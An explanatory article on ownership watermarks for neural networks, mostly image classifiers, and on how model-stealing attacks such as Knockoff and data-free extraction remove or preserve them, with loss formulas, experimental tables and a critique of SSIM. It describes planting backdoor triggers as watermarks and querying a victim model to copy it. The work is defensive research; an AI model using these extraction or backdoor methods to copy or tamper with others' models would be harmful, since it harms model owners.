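# Ownership watermarks against model stealing in speech, text, image-generation and captioning models

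## What is an ownership watermark, and what does model stealing do to it?

An ownership watermark is a secret behaviour that a developer trains into a neural network to recognise copies of it later. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the program does its task well. Training a good one takes data, expert design and a great deal of computing. Many companies recover the cost by selling access over the internet. Customers send inputs and get the model's answers back, while the weights stay on the company's servers. An ownership watermark identifies the model, whereas the hidden patterns that some developers put into the pictures or text their models produce identify the outputs.

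The owner trains a model and embeds a watermark in it. This is the victim model, which the thief tries to copy. The thief wants a model that performs about as well and preferably lacks the watermark, without paying to develop one. The verifier, who may be the owner or a judge, must decide whether a suspect model derives from the victim. The verifier may miss a real copy or accuse an honest developer whose model is clean, meaning that it does the same task but never had the watermark.

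A useful scheme has to keep both errors rare. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of watermarks for image classifiers (models that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes), calls for robustness, meaning that copies retain the mark, and integrity, meaning that independently trained models lack it. Robustness is not enough on its own, because a test that always returned "stolen" would detect every copy. The verifier therefore measures how much of the owner's secret the suspect model reproduces and compares that share with the scheme's threshold.

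### White-box and black-box verification

In white-box verification, the verifier reads the suspect model's weights or the internal signals of its layers, where the owner has hidden a string of bits. In black-box verification, the verifier only sends inputs and reads the answers. Three of the eleven schemes that Lukas and colleagues tested need white-box access. Black-box checks suit the commercial setting better, since a thief who sells a copy as an online service has no reason to hand over the weights. A deeper problem with marks in the weights is that a thief who has seen only the victim's answers builds a network with its own weights, so bits written into the victim's weights are not copied directly into it.

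*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) sets out the basic black-box watermarking scheme. The weakness in the title is the spare capacity of large networks, which lets an attacker plant a backdoor that makes the network give wrong answers on a few chosen inputs and behave normally on all others. In this scheme, the owner plants the backdoor as a watermark.

The owner begins by making a key. In the experiments, this was a set of 100 abstract images, each given a randomly chosen class as its label, such as "automobile". Each image is a watermark sample, and its label is the target output. The owner then puts the images and labels into a cryptographic commitment, which hides them from everyone else and prevents the owner from changing them later. Publishing the commitments with a time stamp prevents anyone from inventing a key after seeing a model.

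Next, the owner trains the network on the ordinary data and the watermark samples together. Adi and colleagues added two secret images to each batch of training data, which worked better than adding four or eight.

When a suspect model appears, the owner opens the boxes for the verifier. The verifier checks that the contents match the published commitments and that the secret labels are wrong for those images, then sends the images to the suspect model. If nearly all the answers agree with the secret labels, the verifier concludes that the model is the owner's.

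The check works because an unrelated model is unlikely to classify that particular abstract image as an automobile. Researchers score it with the watermark success rate, the share of watermark samples that get the target label. The watermarked models scored 100% on both CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Clean models scored 7.0% and 1.0%, close to what guessing would give. The watermark barely changed ordinary accuracy, which was 93.42% without it and 93.81% with it on CIFAR-10, and 74.01% and 73.67% on CIFAR-100.

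Each verification reveals some of the secret images, and anyone who sees them can retrain a model to respond to them differently. Adi and colleagues consider this acceptable when a trusted judge runs the test, and they sketch an extension for proving ownership without revealing the key.

They also tried to remove the watermark as a thief with the weights might, by continuing to train the network on as many examples and for as many rounds as in the original training. The watermark survived when the owner had embedded it from the start of training. But their formal guarantee covers only attackers who have far less time than it takes to train a good model. They grant that someone with unlimited computing and an unlimited supply of correct labels can always train a new network without the watermark. A victim model that answers queries comes close to providing that supply of labels.

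### How a thief copies a model through its answers

Model stealing, often called model extraction, means training a copy of a model from its inputs and outputs, without access to its weights. In the standard procedure, described in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), the thief sends a set of inputs to the victim model, records the outputs, and trains a new network, the stolen model, to reproduce them.

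What comes back may be a soft label or a hard label. A soft label is the full list of class probabilities; a hard label is only the top class. For a smudged handwritten 7, a soft label might put 85% on "7", 12% on "1" and the rest on other digits, where the hard label would be just "7". The soft label carries much more information per query, because it shows how the victim ranks the alternatives. With N queries x₁ to x_N, the thief adjusts the copy S until its probabilities match those of the victim V, by making this quantity as small as possible:

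−(1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ Vₖ(xᵢ) · log Sₖ(xᵢ)

Here Vₖ(xᵢ) is the probability the victim assigns to class k on query i, and Sₖ(xᵢ) is the probability the copy assigns. With hard labels, Vₖ is 1 for the top class and 0 for all others.

Engineers have a respectable version of the same procedure, distillation, in which a smaller "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Attacks differ mainly in where the inputs come from:

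- Jacobian-based augmentation, from Papernot and colleagues' *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), starts with a few real examples and repeatedly shifts them in the directions in which the half-trained copy's output changes most, querying the victim on each new batch.
- Knockoff queries the victim with publicly available data, such as photographs from the ImageNet collection, and according to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) the thief needs to know neither the victim's design nor its training data, nor even what its classes mean.
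- Data-free stealing, as in Truong and colleagues' *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), uses a second network to invent inputs on which copy and victim disagree, and trains the copy on those.

An attacker with no data needs more queries. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports millions, compared with thousands for Knockoff.

Owners cannot easily block model stealing. A thief's queries may look just like a customer's. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) points out that rounding the probabilities a model returns, or adding noise to them, also makes the service worse for honest users. An owner who cannot prevent the theft can still use a watermark to try to prove it afterwards.

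Copying models through queries became a diplomatic dispute between the US and China in September 2026. The NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models. It granted that distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is itself a legitimate technique. China's commerce ministry replied, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), that distillation is common practice and that American firms use it too. According to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to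 train competitors. A watermark could at most help with the factual part of this dispute, whether one model was trained on another's answers. The watermarks discussed here were also developed around image classifiers, which are very different from the chatbots that the agencies have in mind.

### Why the copy lacks the secret answers

The formula above adds up the mismatch between copy and victim over the thief's queries only. The thief draws those queries from public collections or from data that resembles the task, and does not have the owner's secret images. No term in the sum depends on the copy's output on a watermark sample, so training never pushes the copy towards the secret label.

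Jia and colleagues give a small example in which a model takes two numbers x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if their sum exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. The secret rule is to output 1 whenever x₂ is −1, for any x₁. On ordinary inputs, the victim model computes the score x₁ + x₂ − 1 and outputs 1 if the score is positive. Jia and colleagues chose its weights so that when x₂ = −1 the score becomes x₁, which also makes the output 1.

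The thief queries the victim with ordinary pairs of numbers and trains a network of the same shape. On ordinary inputs, the copy's score is 0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1, which closely matches the victim's. At x₂ = −1, however, the parts of the copy that handle x₂ contribute nothing. The score becomes 0.96x₁ − 1, which never rises above −0.04, so the copy outputs 0 and the watermark is lost. The victim used the same unit for the task and the secret rule, but this did not preserve the watermark because the thief's inputs never reached the region where the secret rule applied.

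In real networks the separation usually goes further. Jia and colleagues trained a network with 32 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and watermarked it by giving a wrong label to digits with a small white square in the corner. The marked digits activated different units from the ordinary ones, and fewer of them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTracer*, saw a similar split in a larger network watermarked with the abstract images of Adi and colleagues. Spare capacity lets the owner add a watermark with almost no loss of accuracy, but it also lets the network store the secret apart from everything the thief wants. Coupling methods are meant to reduce this separation by tying the secret to the features of the main task.

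To measure the loss, Jia and colleagues trained victim models with a plain watermark, using the ordinary training objective as Adi and colleagues had done. They then stole each victim by training a fresh network on its answers instead of the true labels. They assumed a strong thief who knew the victim's architecture and used the victim's training inputs as queries. The success rates below are net of the rate at which a clean model gives the same answers.

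| Task | Victim accuracy | Victim watermark success | Stolen model accuracy | Stolen model watermark success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.03% | 99.98% | 98.79% | 0.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 90.48% | 98.76% | 89.80% | 8.96% |
| Speech Commands (spoken words) | 98.11% | 98.67% | 97.30% | 3.55% |
| Fashion MNIST, deeper network | 91.64% | 75.60% | 91.05% | 5.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.82% | 19.90% | 81.62% | 7.83% |
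| CIFAR-100 | 54.11% | 8.37% | 47.42% | 8.31% |

The MNIST row shows the effect most clearly. The stolen model's accuracy was only a quarter of a percentage point below the victim's, but it lost almost all of the watermark, and the thief did nothing beyond ordinary training on ordinary inputs. The two CIFAR rows are weak evidence either way because the victim models had barely learned the watermark.

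Lukas and colleagues surveyed eleven early watermarking schemes and note that the robustness claims for most of them did not specify whether model stealing was included. None of the schemes withstood every removal attack the researchers tried.

Model stealing does not always remove a watermark completely, but it came close with the abstract-image watermark. Yang and colleagues ran Jacobian-based, Knockoff and data-free attacks against it on CIFAR-100, each with soft and with hard labels, and the watermark's success fell from 100% to between 0 and 3% in all six cases. The two data-free results mean little because those copies were only about 3% accurate at the task, too low to be useful to a thief. The Knockoff copies are a fairer test, with accuracies of 38.26% and 33.25% against the victim's 48.29%, and they also lost the watermark.

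On CIFAR-10, though, the soft-label Knockoff copy still gave the secret answer to 43.78% of the watermark samples, compared with 9.66% for a clean model. That is well over the 20% threshold Yang and colleagues use for calling a model stolen. This is likely because Knockoff's public photographs range far beyond the task, so some are similar enough to the abstract images to teach the copy part of the watermark.

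## Why do some watermarks survive stealing in image classifiers?

The thief never sends the owner's secret images to the victim model, so a watermark survives only if it affects the model's answers to other images. Most designs aim for this by tying the watermark to the features the model uses for its main task.

Each layer of a classifier encodes a picture's features as a list of numbers, called its representation, and the network computes its class probabilities from the last of these lists. Each representation can be treated as a point in space, with pictures that the network handles alike lying close together. A plain watermark usually forms a separate cluster, and the thief's queries never fall near it. Coupling moves that cluster in among the real pictures.

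### Mixing the watermark with a real class

Jia and colleagues do this with an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. To make an entangled watermark, the owner picks a source class and a target class, adds a small mark to pictures of the source class, and labels the marked pictures as the target class. The extra term then mixes the marked pictures with genuine pictures of the target class. It uses the soft nearest neighbour loss:

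SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / T) ÷ Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / T) ]

xᵢ is the representation of picture i, N is the number of pictures, and ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the distance between two representations. The sum over j covers the other pictures in the same group as picture i, and the sum over k covers all the other pictures. The temperature T sets how quickly a picture's weight in these sums shrinks with distance. When two groups lie far apart, nearly all of a picture's close neighbours belong to its own group, so the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. When two equally large groups overlap completely, the fraction is about ½ and the loss is about 0.69.

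The marked pictures form one group and the genuine target-class pictures the other. Because the owner wants them to overlap, the loss enters with a minus sign:

L = L_CE − κ Σₗ SNNLₗ

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, l indexes the network's layers, and κ sets the weight of the mixing term. Training alternates between several ordinary batches that use only L_CE and one batch of watermark samples and target-class pictures that uses the whole formula. The owner also places the mark where it most affects the mixing term.

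Across six test settings, Jia and colleagues found that their watermark had an average success rate of 38.39% on stolen models, compared with 5.77% for a plain watermark. It lowered the victim model's accuracy by an average of 0.81 percentage points. Success on stolen models was highest for handwritten digits, at 65.68%. On CIFAR-10, it was only 18.74% and varied widely between runs (±12.3 points).

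Part of the problem on CIFAR-10 was that the victim had learned the watermark poorly, with a success rate of 25.74%. Jia and colleagues used a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its input to its output, and found that such networks keep the marked pictures separate more easily. But weak embedding isn't the whole explanation, because when *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reran the method on CIFAR-10, the victim gave the secret answer every time, and copies stolen with Knockoff still gave it only 15.00% of the time.

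### Building the secret from the task's own pictures

An alternative is to make the watermark samples out of things the thief's queries are likely to contain anyway. Lv, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MEA-Defender*, combine pictures from two source classes. In their CIFAR-10 example, the owner crops a picture of an automobile, pastes it over the right half of a picture of an airplane, and labels the result "bird". The loss has three parts:

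L = α₁L_utility + α₂L_wm + α₃L_eva

L_utility is the ordinary task loss. The watermark loss L_wm consists of a combination loss and a verification loss, weighted by β₁ and β₂:

L_wm = β₁L_com + β₂L_ver

L_com = KL(f(x_wm), f(x_auto)) + KL(f(x_wm), f(x_plane))

Here f(x) is the model's output for a picture x, x_wm is the combined picture, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and equals 0 when they match. The combination loss keeps the output for the combined picture close to the outputs for ordinary automobiles and airplanes. The verification loss L_ver is the usual classification loss with "bird" as the correct label.

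These two aims conflict, since one favours outputs typical of automobiles and airplanes and the other favours "bird". Lv and colleagues could not find fixed loss weights that balanced them well, so they used an existing algorithm that recomputes the weights during training to try to find an update that improves every part of the loss at once.

A model trained on these samples may also answer "bird" to automobiles and airplanes combined in other ways, which could reveal the watermark. To reduce this risk, the owner adds an evasion loss, L_eva, which trains the model on many such mixtures, each labeled as either an automobile or an airplane. This term cut the share of other mixtures that triggered the watermark in the victim from 51.68% to 5.32%.

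Lv and colleagues explain the watermark's survival by where the combined pictures land in the feature space. In a clean model, these pictures lie between the automobile and airplane clusters, but in the watermarked model they merge with the genuine birds. A copy trained on the victim's answers to ordinary bird pictures learns to label that region "bird", so it should label the combined pictures "bird" too. This explanation is incomplete, because the copy has its own weights and may not place a combined picture where the victim does.

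The ablation, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, is better evidence. With the verification loss alone, the watermark succeeded 80.80% of the time on the victim model and 26.95% on the stolen one. Adding the combination loss raised these figures to 100% and 76.20%. The combination loss alone did nothing useful, since it doesn't use the secret label.

### One DeepTracer sample from start to finish

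DeepTracer extends this idea by using four source classes instead of two and shrinking the pictures rather than cropping them. Yang and colleagues argue that two classes cover too little of what the model has learned and that cropping throws away parts of the pictures.

The owner begins with a clean model trained on CIFAR-10, runs the training pictures through it to get a representation of each, and averages these by class to get ten centre points. The owner then sorts the ten points into four clusters with K-means, which chooses cluster centres to minimise the total squared distance from each point to the centre of its cluster. From each cluster, the owner takes the class nearest the centre, which on CIFAR-10 gives airplane, cat, horse and truck. The owner does this to get a varied set of classes, since four picked at random might all be similar animals. Compared with random choice, this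 selection raised watermark success by 9.35 points on stolen models and lowered it by 4.39 points on clean models.

To make a watermark sample from CIFAR-10, the owner takes one picture each of an airplane, a cat, a horse and a truck. The owner shrinks each picture from 32 by 32 pixels to 16 by 16 and tiles the four in a two-by-two grid, which gives a picture of the original size.

To choose the secret label, the owner shows many such grids to the clean model and averages the probabilities it gives each class. "Frog" has the lowest average, so every grid gets the label "frog". An honest competitor's model is therefore unlikely to give the secret label.

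The owner next trains the victim model on ordinary pictures and labelled grids together. Grids make up 1% of the data for the first 100 passes through it and 10% for another 100. The loss is:

L = L_pri + λ₁L_wm + λ₂(λ₃L_intra + λ₄L_inter)

L_intra = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖fᵢ − c(yᵢ)‖²

L_inter = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ max(0, m − ‖fᵢ − cⱼ‖)², over all classes j other than yᵢ

L_pri is the loss on ordinary pictures, and L_wm is the classification loss on the grids. L_intra and L_inter make up the same-class coupling loss, where fᵢ is the last-layer output for picture i, yᵢ is its label, cⱼ is the centre of class j, and m is a minimum distance. L_intra pulls each picture towards the centre of its labelled class, and L_inter pushes it away from other centres that are closer than m. The grids are labelled "frog", so both terms place them beside the real frogs.

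Lv and colleagues' combination loss pulls the combined pictures towards their source classes, which works against the secret label. DeepTracer's coupling loss pulls in the same direction as the label, so fixed weights are enough (λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, λ₃ = 0.01 and λ₄ = 3).

Before deployment, the owner simulates the theft to choose which grids to use as evidence. They query the victim with pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and train a substitute on the outputs. They then find the grids that both the victim and the substitute classify as "frog" but the clean model does not. Of these, they keep the 2,000 that the substitute classifies as "frog" with the highest confidence.

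To check a suspected model, the owner sends it these 2,000 grids and counts how many it classifies as "frog". The victim classified all of them as "frog" and the clean model none. A copy stolen with Knockoff, using soft labels, classified 98.75% of them as "frog". That copy classified 75.87% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 85.59% for the victim.

### Which part does the work?

Yang and colleagues also used DeepTracer to train victim models on CIFAR-10 with different parts of the loss switched off, then stole each model. All versions kept the ordinary task loss, and none used the filters.

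| Added loss terms | Victim accuracy | Victim watermark success | Stolen model accuracy | Stolen model watermark success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_wm | 84.94% | 99.99% | 75.07% | 82.30% |
| L_intra | 84.36% | 56.86% | 75.83% | 1.71% |
| L_inter | 82.22% | 0.06% | 76.47% | 0.10% |
| L_wm and L_intra | 85.41% | 99.97% | 75.78% | 89.62% |
| L_wm and L_inter | 84.94% | 99.99% | 75.07% | 84.35% |
| L_intra and L_inter | 84.16% | 64.38% | 75.88% | 5.58% |
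| All three | 85.59% | 100.00% | 75.87% | 94.61% |

The samples contribute most to the watermark's survival. With only the ordinary classification loss on the grids, the stolen model gave the secret answer 82.30% of the time. Adding the coupling loss raised this by 12.31 percentage points. It did not reduce accuracy on the main task, since the full version had the most accurate victim.

L_inter's separate contribution is less certain. The rows for L_wm alone and for L_wm with L_inter match to two decimal places in three of four columns, which is unusual for separately trained networks and may be a copying error.

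Filtering raised the success rate on the stolen model from 94.61% to 95.86% and then to 98.75%. It changes only the owner's queries, not the models. It also discards any grid that the owner's clean model classifies as a frog, so that model is guaranteed to score 0%. Other clean models are a fairer test, and one trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way scored 0.06%.

Using four source classes instead of two helped only slightly. Without filtering, the result on the stolen model was 92.12% with two classes, 94.61% with four, 93.75% with six and 81.84% with eight. With eight classes, each picture becomes too small and distorted to keep its features.

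### Compression as the secret mark

Watermark samples with grids or pasted halves are easy to spot, so a thief who runs a copied model as a service could refuse to answer queries that look like ownership tests. *ComMark* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses watermark samples that look like ordinary photographs. The secret mark is the loss of fine detail caused by JPEG-style compression.

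The owner first separates the picture's brightness from its colour and cuts it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The discrete cosine transform rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, from broad and smooth (low frequency) to fine and busy (high frequency). F(u, v) is the strength of one such pattern. The owner divides it by an entry in a table, rounds to a whole number and multiplies back:

F′(u, v) = round(F(u, v) / Q(u, v)) × Q(u, v)

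If the entry Q is 20, a weak pattern with strength 9 becomes 0 and disappears, while one with strength 33 becomes 40 and stays. JPEG tables have larger entries for fine patterns, which the human eye hardly notices, so those mostly disappear. Reversing the transform gives a picture that looks the same as before. Yang and colleagues use a quality setting of 90 out of 100, and the difference stays invisible even when magnified three times.

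The owner compresses 10% of the training pictures in this way, gives them all one randomly chosen target label, and trains with:

L = L_pri + αL_wm + βL_attk + γL_sim

L_pri and L_wm are the classification losses on ordinary and compressed pictures. L_attk repeats both on pictures that the owner has altered in ten common ways, including cropping, rotation, blur and other compression formats. This teaches the model to recognise its mark after such changes and not to mistake the changes themselves for the mark. L_sim compares pairs of pictures:

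L_sim = (1/2N) Σᵢ [ yᵢdᵢ² + (1 − yᵢ) max(0, m − dᵢ)² ]

Here dᵢ is the distance between the two representations in pair i, and yᵢ is 1 if they share a label and 0 if not. Like DeepTracer's coupling loss, the loss pulls together representations of pictures with the same label and pushes the others apart, but it does so using pairs, without class centres.

JPEG is among the most common ways to store a photograph, so an honest customer who sends a picture compressed in nearly the same way as the trigger might receive the secret label. Yang and colleagues tested ComMark against six other operations, including noise, blur and the WEBP format, and none triggered the watermark more than 18.99% of the time. These tests don't show how often it would be triggered by customers who use JPEG itself.

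### Training the victim against a simulated thief

In T2S, by Mei and colleagues, the owner trains a simulated stolen copy alongside the victim model and adjusts the victim whenever the copy fails to pick up the secret. DeepTracer's owner also uses a substitute copy, but does so after training, to select samples.

Each round has two steps. The simulated copy, with weights θ_S, first takes a small training step towards matching the victim's probabilities on ordinary pictures:

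θ_S ← θ_S − λ ∂L_KD/∂θ_S

L_KD is the mismatch between the two models' answers. The owner then measures the copy's loss L_WM on the watermark samples, which the copy has never seen. Since the copy's new weights depend on the victim's answers, and so on the victim's weights θ_T, the owner can work out how to change the victim so that the copy would have done better:

∂L_WM/∂θ_T = ∂L_WM/∂θ_S · ∂θ_S/∂θ_T

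The owner changes the victim accordingly, adding the ordinary task loss with weight α to protect accuracy. This calculation needs second-order derivatives, which take a lot of memory. On a ResNet-18, a mid-sized residual network, one pass through CIFAR-10 took 425 seconds and 4.9 GB on a single graphics card. One or two passes are usually enough because the owner starts with a victim that already has a plain watermark.

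An ablation by Mei and colleagues suggests that watermark samples need not resemble the task. They tried three kinds of sample on CIFAR-10 and stole each victim with soft-label Knockoff. Adding simulated theft to the victim's training raised watermark success on the copy from 52.33% to 94.47% with unrelated pictures, from 31.30% to 99.73% with two-class mixtures of the sort Lv and colleagues use, and from 3.73% to 99.87% with a pattern optimised to capture the features of trucks. Samples built from task features could therefore do worse than unrelated pictures under ordinary training, and even unrelated pictures survived once training directly rewarded survival. Drawing samples from the task's own classes thus appears to be only one way to get the watermark into the victim's ordinary answers.

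*SEW* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed for models with publicly released weights, where an attacker reconstructs an approximate version of the secret mark and trains the model to ignore it. To make the watermark respond only to the exact mark, the method also trains the model on near-copies of the mark with the true labels, much as Lv and colleagues' evasion loss does for other mixtures. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues did not test model stealing, reasoning that anyone with enough data and computing power for it would sooner train their own model, so it is unknown whether such a narrow watermark would pass to a stolen copy.

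### What happened on stolen classifiers

The table gives the main soft-label result for each design on CIFAR-10. The thief's pictures differ from row to row, so the table does not rank the designs.

| Design | Tested by | Thief's query pictures | Victim accuracy | Stolen model accuracy | Stolen model watermark success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled watermarks | Jia and colleagues | Victim's training pictures | 85.41% | 81.78% | 18.74%, net of the clean-model rate |
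| MEA-Defender | Lv and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 81.82% | 81.70% | 97.93% |
| DeepTracer | Yang and colleagues | Public photographs | 85.59% | 75.87% | 98.75% |
| ComMark | Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 88.12% | 72.32% | 98.93% |
| T2S | Mei and colleagues | Victim's training pictures | 89.54% | 86.87% | 99.87% |

All the watermarks except the entangled ones were tested against the Knockoff attack. MEA-Defender also reached 84.40% under plain distillation and 97.50% under Jacobian-based augmentation, and the stolen copies were about as accurate as the victim model.

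High watermark success means most when the copy is accurate enough to be useful. In the ComMark tests on traffic signs, a Knockoff copy gave the target label to every watermark sample but classified only 4.69% of ordinary signs correctly, against the victim's 94.06%. A copy that gives the target label to almost everything would produce the same results and be useless to a thief. DeepTracer has a milder version of this problem on ImageNet, a thousand-class collection of photographs. Watermark success on the copies was above 99%, but their accuracy was only 18% to 20%, compared with 57% to 64% for the victims.

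The most accurate DeepTracer copies did not carry the strongest watermark. In a separate set of CIFAR-10 experiments, a thief who queried with CIFAR-10 pictures got a copy with 83.49% accuracy and 83.45% watermark success. Querying with Tiny ImageNet lowered accuracy to 81.37% but raised watermark success to 99.85%. Yang and colleagues suggest that more varied pictures expose more of the features in the grids. Mei and colleagues saw a smaller difference in the same direction and propose that learning the main task partly offsets the watermark, but less so on data unlike the victim's.

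The thief's choice of network also matters. When the thief queried with CIFAR-10 images but trained a DenseNet-161, a much deeper network than the victim's, the copy was 83.30% accurate and gave the secret answer only 42.30% of the time. That rate is far above a clean model's, but Yang and colleagues present the watermark as something a thief inevitably learns along with the task, and this copy learned nearly all of the task but less than half of the watermark.

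Results for the same method also vary between papers. Mei and colleagues left MEA-Defender out of their comparison because its published CIFAR-10 results ranged from 84.40% to 71.05% and their own attempts gave even lower results. Part of that range arises because the two figures come from different networks, but the network that scored 84.40% also scored 76.20% elsewhere in Lv and colleagues' paper.

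The disagreement on CIFAR-100 is much larger. Under soft-label Knockoff, MEA-Defender's watermark success on stolen models was 0.00% in the DeepTracer tests and 99.27% in the ComMark tests, although the two papers share a lead author. The victim models had different architectures, but that seems a weak explanation for a 99-point gap. Each team's figures for its own design are probably more informative than its figures for rival designs.

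### What depends on pictures, and what depends on class labels

Some watermarking steps work only on images. For example, four photographs can be shrunk and tiled into one, and their subjects stay recognisable. A sentence cannot be shrunk to a quarter of its length without losing meaning, and four spoken words cannot be played in the same instant without overlapping. ComMark's colour separation, pixel blocks and reliance on details the eye overlooks are also specific to images, as is the white square that Jia and colleagues put in a corner. For sound and text, owners need other ways to combine or alter samples.

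The losses transfer more easily to other types of input. The soft nearest neighbour loss, the coupling loss, ComMark's pairwise loss and the K-means step all compare vectors inside the network, whatever the input. T2S needs a set of watermark samples and a copy that learns from the victim's outputs, and its update rule doesn't depend on pixels.

Class labels are harder to do without. DeepTracer uses them to find its four source classes, choose the least likely answer, compute the centres in its coupling loss, and decide whether a grid passes the filters. ComMark needs only a target label and a way to tell whether two samples share a label. MEA-Defender's combination loss compares outputs with those of two named classes.

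Lv and colleagues adapted their design to encoders, networks that output a representation instead of a class. They replaced the label "bird" in the loss with the representation of a real bird picture, so they still needed to know which pictures were birds. Copies of a CIFAR-10 encoder kept 71.19% to 85.97% of the watermark, depending on the attack.

A model that generates images or captions doesn't choose from a fixed list of classes, so "the least likely class" has no direct equivalent. The owner also can't just count how often the suspect model answers "frog". A copied image generator might return a picture similar but not identical to the secret one, so the owner needs a similarity score.

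## How do accuracy, SSIM and BLEU-4 measure a model's usefulness and its watermark?

Researchers usually test an ownership watermark by scoring each model twice, once on its ordinary task and once on the watermark. They often use the same metric for both scores and change only what they compare the output with.

| Task | On ordinary inputs ("Acc") | On watermark samples ("WSR") |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures, sounds or texts | Share of inputs that get the correct label | Share of samples that get the target label |
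| Generating pictures | SSIM between the output and the correct picture | SSIM between the output and the target picture |
| Captioning pictures | BLEU-4 between the caption and human-written captions | BLEU-4 between the caption and the target sentence |

The labels "Acc" and "WSR" come from the DeepTracer paper, where Yang and colleagues put all these tasks into one table. They explain only in a footnote that the image-generation figures are SSIM scores and the captioning figures are BLEU-4 scores. Their ComMark paper uses the same labels, but its definition of WSR fits only classifiers.

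For classifiers, both numbers are percentages of matching answers. On 1,000 watermark samples, a WSR of 75% means the suspect model gave the target label to exactly 750. Neither number includes partial credit, so mistaking a truck for an automobile lowers accuracy as much as mistaking it for a frog. SSIM and BLEU-4 do include partial credit, which makes their scores harder to interpret.

### SSIM compares two pictures window by window

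SSIM, the structural similarity index, dates from 2004. Engineers use it mostly to judge how much compression, blur or noise has damaged a picture. A program slides a small window, often 11 by 11 pixels, across both pictures and compares what lies under it at each position. For a window x in one picture and the matching window y in the other, it computes three terms:

Luminance: l = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁) ÷ (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)

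Contrast: c = (2σₓσᵧ + C₂) ÷ (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)

Structure: s = (σₓᵧ + C₃) ÷ (σₓσᵧ + C₃)

Here μ is the average brightness in a window and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how much the brightness varies. The covariance σₓᵧ is positive when both windows get brighter and darker in the same places. The constants keep the fractions stable when the other quantities are close to zero. With brightness running from 0 to 255, the usual choices are C₁ = (0.01 × 255)² ≈ 6.5, C₂ = (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.5 and C₃ = C₂/2.

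A window's score is l × c × s, and the whole picture's score is the average over all windows. Identical pictures score 1, and the theoretical minimum is −1. According to *DSSIM* (2022), most scores in practice are positive, because a window's score falls below 0 only when its covariance is negative.

Suppose every window of a picture has an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 40. A copy with exactly half the brightness everywhere has windows with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. The luminance term is 0.80, the contrast term is 0.81, and the structure term is 1 because the pattern is unchanged. The copy scores about 0.64, the product of the three, although it is recognisably the same picture.

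### Different shapes on the same black background

Two pictures of 100 by 100 pixels might both be pure black except for a central square of 40 by 40 pixels, which contains a shoe in one picture and a shirt in the other. An 11-by-11 window fits into each picture in 90 × 90 = 8,100 positions. It touches the central square in 50 × 50 = 2,500 of them and covers only black in the other 5,600.

In a window that is all black in both images, every μ and σ is 0, so each term is a constant divided by itself and the window scores 1. Even if the other 2,500 windows all scored 0, the average for the shoe and the shirt would be 5,600 ÷ 8,100 ≈ 0.69, so two different objects would score higher than a picture and its dimmed copy.

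The size of this effect depends on how much empty space an image has relative to the window. Fashion MNIST, the clothing dataset that both Yang papers use for image generation, has black backgrounds, but its pictures are only 28 by 28 pixels. If a garment fills a strip 14 pixels wide down the middle, every 11-by-11 window touches it. Smaller windows, or windows that give little weight to their outer pixels, restore some of the effect.

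A small change in brightness can also spoil the perfect match between empty windows. *Understanding SSIM* (2020), a detailed critique of the index, compares a black picture with one of brightness 2 out of 255. Viewers can hardly see the difference, but the formula gives a score of only about 0.62. Against a brightness of 26, still a very dark grey, the score is close to 0. Two nearly white pictures that differ by 2 levels score almost 1.

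A stolen generator that has learned the watermark could reproduce the secret shoe perfectly, add an invisible grey haze to the background, and score at most 0.74 in the example above. A generator that has not learned the watermark and draws a shirt on pure black would get a similar score, 0.69 or more.

### How far SSIM agrees with human eyes

*Understanding SSIM* lists other cases where SSIM doesn't match what people see. Programs commonly convert colour pictures to grey before scoring them, so colours that look clearly different can score about 0.99. Windows near a sharp edge tend to score close to 1 even when noise covers the whole picture. A uniform grey picture and a fine black-and-white checkerboard can look the same from a normal distance but score near 0. The paper also cites work showing that SSIM without its constants tracks squared pixel error very closely, which weakens the claim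 that SSIM models human vision.

SSIM can also be unreliable when images differ in position or sharpness. *CSIM* (2024) cites a study of medical images in which SSIM gave high scores to misaligned pictures and rose as blurring increased. But a variant, CW-SSIM, tolerates small shifts and rotations better, so ordinary SSIM can be too strict about position as well as too lenient.

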